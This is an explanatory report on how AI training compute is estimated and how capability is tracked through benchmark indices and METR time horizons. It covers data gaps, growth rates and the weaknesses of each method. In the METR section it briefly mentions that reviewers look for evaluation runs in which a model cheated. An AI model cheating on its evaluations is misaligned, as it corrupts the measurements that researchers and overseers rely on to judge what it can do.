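Epoch AI collects the results of these methods in one public database of models from 1950 to the present. Its *Inclusion* page requires each model in the database to be reliably documented, to learn from data and to have actually been trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one further test, such as setting a record on a recognised benchmark, having over a million monthly users, or costing more than $1 million to train (or more than 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher). Historical importance also counts, and staff can add models at their discretion. Epoch AI gives the citation threshold as 5,000 in *Inclusion* but 1,000 in its overview.

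Epoch AI's database grew from 3,545 models in June 2026 to 3,731 in November, of which 1,128 were notable. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI says it usually adds the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models developed since 2018. Epoch AI prioritizes the version that used the most compute when a developer releases a model in several sizes, so the database is a better record of large training runs than of typical ones.

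The confidence grades described earlier are meant as 90% intervals. Each grade reflects the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and amount of data. A model can therefore be labelled "Speculative" even if its developer published the parameter count. In one of Epoch AI's examples, an estimate can still be "Confident" if only utilisation is unknown, because the typical range is narrow. In another, the researchers behind MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one V100 but not the number format. The format could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4, so the estimate is graded "Likely".

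Epoch AI leaves the training compute field blank when it can't make a reasonable estimate, and most records have no figure. It also flags 521 models that used, or may have used, at least 10^23 FLOP, so a model can be counted as large without an exact figure. But Epoch AI's interactive charts show only models with a value to plot. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, so a highly capable model with no compute estimate is hard to rank.

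These gaps are mostly in data on closed models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 models, taking compute figures mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data. All 35 open-weight models had a figure, compared with only 8 of the 27 closed models. None of the closed models from 2026 had one. Costa chose the models for an analysis of compute and capability, so the exact shares don't describe the whole industry. Still, a chart of recent training compute could easily consist mostly of open-weight models, and a reader could mistake the missing data for a slowdown at the largest companies.

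A compute figure in the database may not have been published by the developer. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation for 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models against indicators from the transparency index. Only 2 met the standard for disclosing the compute of the final training run, although 37 disclosed the size of the training data. Some of the 39 that fell short on compute gave chip-hours or a compute budget without explaining the method or which stage of training it covered. The two audits together suggest that most compute figures for open models are estimates, but usually good ones, because outsiders can multiply a published parameter count by a published number of tokens.

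Stanford HAI reports that those inputs and the training times are also missing for several of the largest closed models, so both formulas lack at least one input.

### What the formulas leave out

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens works for pretraining, where the model processes a known body of text. During RL, the model also generates its own attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and the developer then trains the model on some or all of them. To estimate RL compute, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many the developer trained it on.

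The hardware formula can cover RL in principle, but utilisation is lower and less certain for RL than for pretraining. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) assumed 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, they assumed 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At such low rates, an outsider who applied the usual 30–50% to a chip count that included RL would overestimate the compute.

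The amount of RL also varies greatly between models. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it put RL at about one-fifth of pretraining compute, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during RL. Leaving out RL would have caused only a small error in the estimate of R1-Zero's compute, but an operation used for RL had a very different effect from one used for pretraining. RL's share of compute has since grown quickly, so ignoring it probably causes a larger error for newer models.

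Developers also use other models during training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a much larger model called Behemoth. A developer can also use one model to write training text for another. Microsoft relied unusually heavily on such synthetic data to train phi-4, and generating the data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. RL may need a separate reward model to judge the answers, and training and running that model also takes compute.

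It isn't obvious how much compute beyond pretraining belongs in a model's total. A student model could not have reached the same ability with so little compute without its teacher, which is a reason to count the teacher's training. But if one teacher trains five students, adding its full compute to each would count the same operations five times. Epoch AI's headline figure includes pretraining and later training but leaves out related compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data. DataHub, which hosts a copy of Epoch's database, lists separate fields for post-training compute and for compute spent on distillation or synthetic data. Keeping them separate seems sensible because readers can then decide what to include.

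Failed runs and experiments are a much larger omission. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough cost estimate for one video model. Leaving its video models out of the final runs would lower the share to about 12%, but that is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on those models.

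These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a somewhat larger share of the operations. An accurate estimate for a released model would still miss most of what the company spent to develop it.

The choice of what to count can reverse a comparison between two models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

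## What has the public record shown about the growth of training compute?

According to public estimates, the training compute of prominent AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since about 2010. That figure has changed little through several revisions of the data. The record since mid-2025 is much weaker, because outsiders have almost no compute figures for the newest closed models.

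### The 2022 analysis

Epoch AI's *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. The researchers took the logarithm of each system's training compute, plotted it against the publication date and fitted a straight line. On a chart of this kind, anything that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line, and the slope gives the factor. If the line rises by 0.64 powers of ten a year, for example, compute grows by 10^0.64, or about 4.4 times. The doubling time follows from the growth factor:

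**doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(annual growth factor)**

Growth of 4.4 times a year therefore means a doubling every 5.6 months and a tenfold increase about every 19 months.

The researchers found that training compute doubled roughly every 21 months until 2010, about as fast as Moore's law (the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Then deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became popular, and the doubling time fell to less than 6 months. They also described a separate trend among very large models, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, in which compute doubled every 10 months. But they based that trend on only 16 models, which they had picked by intuition before finding a statistical rule to justify the choice, and they weren't confident that these models should be separated from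 the rest.

Earlier estimates had been much further apart. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months in a sample of 15 systems. Three years later Lyzhov added seven newer models and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of over two years. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of more than 11 times a year. After five years, a forecast based on that rate would be over 120 times higher than one based on growth of 4.4 times a year. Lohn and Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project future training costs and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

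### The current growth rate and its causes

Epoch AI now puts the growth of training compute for notable models since 2010 at a factor of 4.4 a year, its headline figure. The accompanying regression, which uses 428 models, gives a factor of 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

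These rates describe the whole group and are a poor guide to any single model. Publication date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Estimates for 2025 models alone range from 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP for FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model, to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, about 52,000 times as much.

Epoch AI traced the sources of this growth in models released since 2018 that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one of the three factors. Among models with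 data on all three, the product grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year.

So most of the increase came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Runs can't keep getting 1.53 times longer every year. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to almost a year in three years, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the most cost-effective runs will last at most about nine months. Further growth would then depend almost entirely on chips, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year.

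The leading developers can outpace the chip supply for a while by buying a larger share of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put annual growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. But Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on growth in chip production as their share of the world's computing capacity rises.

### How many models are above each threshold?

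GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. The table combines Epoch AI's most recent public counts.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Data up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 521, including possible cases | November 2026 |
| 10^25 | 33, plus 22 that are probably below it | mid-2025 |
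| 10^26 | 4 (Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4) | September 2025 |
| 10^27 | None known | September 2026 |

The count of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models on the list and gives no figure for 8 others. It included those 8, including OpenAI's o3, because their performance and their developers' resources suggested training on that scale. The list is also old. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models above this threshold every month during 2024, so the true number is probably much higher by now.

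The count for 10^26 FLOP combines two of Epoch AI's tables, which have different estimates for GPT-4.5. The estimate is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the table behind the growth trend and 6.4 × 10^25 in the list of models above 10^25. Claude Opus 4 appears only on the list, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year. In the median scenario, the hardware for that run costs about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and $200 billion by 2030, and the run's compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI then assumed that each year's other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few near the top and many far below.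 It also assumed that the number of notable models with a compute estimate would grow by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. Finally, it drew that number of models for each year at random from the distribution and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

The results depend heavily on investment and on how many developers can afford to compete. If spending on the largest run levels off at $30 billion and only one or two companies keep up, the projection for 2030 falls from 235 models to 61. If that spending reaches $1 trillion and many companies compete, the projection rises to 528. For 2027, the range is about 10 to 80. Epoch AI also tested a simpler version of the method on past data. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 to within 5 on average across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5.

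A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It is based mainly on the same Epoch AI dataset, so any errors in the underlying estimates would affect both forecasts.

Less than a month before the start of 2027, the public record contains 4 models above 10^26 instead of the expected 30 or so. Some of the missing models may exist without a public compute estimate. But the shortfall is probably partly real, since, based on McCandlish's statement, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the threshold.

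### Why did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Each numbered generation of OpenAI's models used to be trained with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. The figures below come from the growth-trend table, except for GPT-5's, which is from a later table by Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | – |
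| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 106 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 163 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 may not have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost the same. It is clearer that GPT-5 broke the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases. Another such increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 30 times the estimate for GPT-5.

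Epoch AI attributes the change mainly to better returns from the later stages of training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New RL techniques for reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new training would match one with $200 million of pretraining. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

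This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Developers need many experiments to get RL right, and each one takes more compute on a larger model. They also need high-quality tasks and data, which take time to prepare. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

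OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that using 100 times GPT-4's pretraining compute would require about 800,000 H100s running for months, more than he thinks OpenAI had in total at the start of 2025. A hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. The same increase every three years might be feasible, though capacity would still have to grow almost fivefold each year.

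GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result.

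Training compute could resume growing under any of these explanations. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders still can't tell whether it did, because the length of GPT-6 Astra's training run isn't public. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

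### How the choice of models affects the trend

The models trained with the most compute aren't always the most capable. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than 3 times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing 5-fold a year, which would multiply it by more than 50 over the same two and a half years. How fast "frontier compute" grew therefore depends on whether the frontier means the largest models or the most capable ones.

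In 2024 Epoch AI calculated the growth rate for several different groups of models.

| Group | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | From 2010 | 4.1 times |
| Top ten by compute at release | From 2010 | 5.3 times |
| Top ten by compute at release | From about 2018 | 4.2 times |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5 times |
| Top ten language models by compute | From about mid-2020 | 5.0 times |

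The figure of 9.5 is high because language models began the period much smaller than the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. Projecting that growth forward would mean assuming that they were still catching up.

The estimated growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI's earlier definition covered models well above the average for their time. Applied to the 2024 data, it gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, compared with 5.3 for the top ten. The size of the top group matters much less, since any cut-off between the top 5 and the top 20 gave a rate of 5.2 to 5.4.

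Two unusual models from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had a larger effect. Both used most of their compute to simulate games of Go. Including them lowers the estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they make the starting point look high. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero also seems to have changed greatly. In 2021 Lyzhov put GPT-3's compute at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's, but in the current table GPT-3's compute is nearly 480 times AlphaGo Zero's. The new figure may leave out the simulated games.

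Errors in the estimates for recent models can also distort the growth rate, especially over a short period. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, estimated compute grew by about 3.9 times a year. If Grok 4's true figure were a third of the estimate, the rate would be 2.4 times a year, and if it were three times the estimate, 6.3. Even larger errors are possible because Grok 4's estimate is speculative. A single estimate has much less influence on a trend fitted to hundreds of models since 2010, which is a good reason to trust the long-run rate more than any claim about a recent acceleration or slowdown. Over the shorter period from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models, but with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

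The rules for what counts as notable also affect recent years more than earlier ones. A very expensive model qualifies immediately, while a small one may need years to collect enough citations. The newest part of the sample therefore contains too many large models, which makes growth look faster than it was. The sample keeps changing too. For 2025, one version of Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, while another version lists 59 and 35.

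Secrecy pushes the measured trend in the opposite direction by removing the largest models from the data. Outsiders are increasingly unable to estimate training compute for the models that matter most, although Stanford HAI reports that compute has continued to rise and notes that it can be estimated independently. In a 2026 table of leading models, Epoch AI left the compute column blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave figures for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4.

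## How is capability tracked from public test results?

Outsiders can test a closed model without knowing its training compute, so the public record of capability has held up much better than the record of compute. But joining the results into one long trend is hard, because most benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two.

### Why one benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark can only separate models that get some of its questions right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a test that is too hard and one that is too easy. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so it can't show which is better.

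Scores on a single benchmark tend to stay near the bottom, climb steeply and then level off near 100%. Someone who saw only the flat part at the end might conclude that AI had stopped improving. A harder benchmark shows differences between the new models again, but the old ones all score close to zero on it, so each replacement starts a new, short series of scores. Many pairs of models also have no test in common, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

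### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI now uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, AECI. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for its slope. The method assumes that:

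**expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases.

Suppose an old model and a new one have only one test in common:

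| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested |
| New model | 95% | 12% |

For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. Reversing the formula gives capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)). The old model's 50% on the easy test puts its capability at 0, and the new model's 95% puts its capability at ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9. The new model's 12% on the hard test puts its capability 2.0 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 4.9. The old model's predicted score on the hard test is therefore σ(0 − 4.9) ≈ 0.7%.

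The hard test's place on the scale depends entirely on that one score of 95%. If the new model had scored 97%, its capability would have been 3.5 and the hard test's difficulty 5.5. A difference of two percentage points changes the estimate by more than 0.5 near the top of a test but by less than 0.1 near the middle. The example also assumes the slopes, because estimating them takes results from many models.

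Ho and colleagues use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model has results on at least four benchmarks. They fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, so they fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses another scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

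A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well, though it can't fully describe the model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. Several Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, so Anthropic has probably concentrated on code. The overall score is much less certain for older models. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is less than half as wide.

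### METR's time horizon

An ECI score means little on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The model is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

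METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives the AI model tools, such as the ability to run code, and lets it attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

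This is almost the same formula as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. But METR mostly measures difficulty directly, by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every task that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

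METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. The table compares horizons from METR's original series with ECI scores, using Epoch AI's records for both.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
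| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. However, Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI as GPT-5 but twice the horizon. The difference in horizon may be noise, because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 2 hours to over 20.

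Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### What happened when the tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6, added to METR's list in February, was already close to the limit of the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explained that METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper bound on its ability.

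In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

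METR published an update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Even in the old suite, the times for long tasks were guessed more often than those for short tasks.

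Records of real work provide another check on benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. That would put the agents' 50% horizon at around two or three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier, was about 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

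The two figures may be closer than they look, because METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI was presumably thinking of its own researchers. Gregory Lewis (2026) mentions in *General capability* that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's own code. Dividing 12 hours by ten gives just over one hour, so familiarity with the work could explain the whole gap. But the tenfold figure comes from one organisation's code and may not apply to OpenAI.

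Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes two other criticisms. The first is that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer scores them all, few penalize mistakes and none involves working with other agents. METR acknowledges this. The second is that the human testers are too few and unrepresentative. This is a serious problem for the length of the horizons but less so for their growth, because if every tester had taken twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

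### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, which it reports as a 90% increase in pace. It used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record when they came out. It fitted a line with one bend to those 17 records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and April 8, 2024 fitted best.

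With so few records, the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. METR's horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. The acceleration could also be a false alarm. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar method on simulated data without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

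Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test in April, asking which curve would have best predicted later results. The researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for four measures:

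- ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code, without external tools

For the first three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, such as o3, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

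Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's restrictions make it unlike the tasks that developers use for RL. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a bend in the trend. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work, and METR's November results on judgement are consistent with that. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the past data are not enough to determine how fast capability will grow.

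### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Capability scores and compute estimates together can show how much of the progress came from better methods. Ho and colleagues assume that:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they looked within families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). The average was 0.168 on the paper's scale. They then calculated b for each model and found that, among the most capable models of their time, it rose by 0.297 a year. They left out distilled models. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

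**e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6**

The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. By this estimate, better methods account for just over half of that and extra compute for the rest.

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give annual gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why. With statistical error included, the annual gain ranges from 1 to 50 times. They also assumed that k is the same at every scale and in every year, because they had too little data to check.

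An error in the compute estimates goes straight into the result. Between two models, the total gain in efficiency is:

**e^(difference in capability / k) × (earlier model's compute / later model's compute)**

If the training compute estimate for the later model is three times too high, the total gain will be three times too low. For example, the paper puts the capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 1.60 and 2.65, and Epoch AI puts their training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. With k at 0.168, the formula gives a total gain of about 165-fold in 2.4 years, or 8-fold per year. But Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The high end of that interval gives a gain of about 5-fold per year, and the low end about 14-fold. In all three results, some of the benefit of GPT-5's longer reasoning when answering is also counted as a gain from training.

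An error in compute estimates that affects every model equally would cancel out. Errors for closed models probably don't cancel out, because the compute for these models is harder to estimate and they make up more of the frontier in recent years. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent Claude models, as Sam McCandlish said, any efficiency estimate that includes those models is too low. Using compute figures inferred from benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, would make the calculation circular.

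### Do the scales have equal units?

Anyone who claims that progress has sped up assumes that one unit of capability means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has this property. In ECI, the logistic curve determines the spacing. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve would space the models differently, and the test results can't show which curve is right. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, and that a higher score still usually means a better model.

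He is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. Those released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Most of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If the new benchmarks exaggerate differences between reasoning models, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

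METR's suite may have a similar flaw. Its shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the others from another, and scores start to rise faster at about the point where models move from the first to the second. ECI and the time horizon might therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share this weakness. WeirdML, a single benchmark that isn't assembled from separate collections, shows no acceleration.

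Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark its own slope so that steeper benchmarks don't distort the capability scores, and it may be working as intended. A separate analysis of METR's data offers some support for a real acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original figures, the best models went from 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024. Because this progress was in the range where difficulty barely rises, allowing for difficulty would probably make the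 later acceleration look larger.

The horizon in hours is an especially poor measure of how much better one model is than another. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. Epoch AI avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the horizon, but nobody has shown that equal steps in the logarithm are equal steps in ability either. The case for some acceleration on tasks with checkable answers is fairly good, but the 90% figure holds only on ECI's own scale.

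### Selective scores and leaked tests

Developers choose how to run their tests and which scores to announce. Results can depend heavily on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation the model may use for each answer. Epoch AI runs some of the ECI benchmarks itself, using consistent methods, but takes other scores from outside sources whose methods vary. ECI treats a missing score as unknown, so a developer could raise its model's ECI score by leaving out the tests on which it did badly. Independent testers also use different settings. For example, ECI's entry for GPT-5 uses high reasoning effort, while METR's uses medium.

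*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model. That gives them many chances to adjust the model until its scores improve, whether or not it gets better at anything else.

METR avoids much of this by running the tests itself, but each evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it can't cover every model. In May 2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It publishes horizons only for public models. Even when METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

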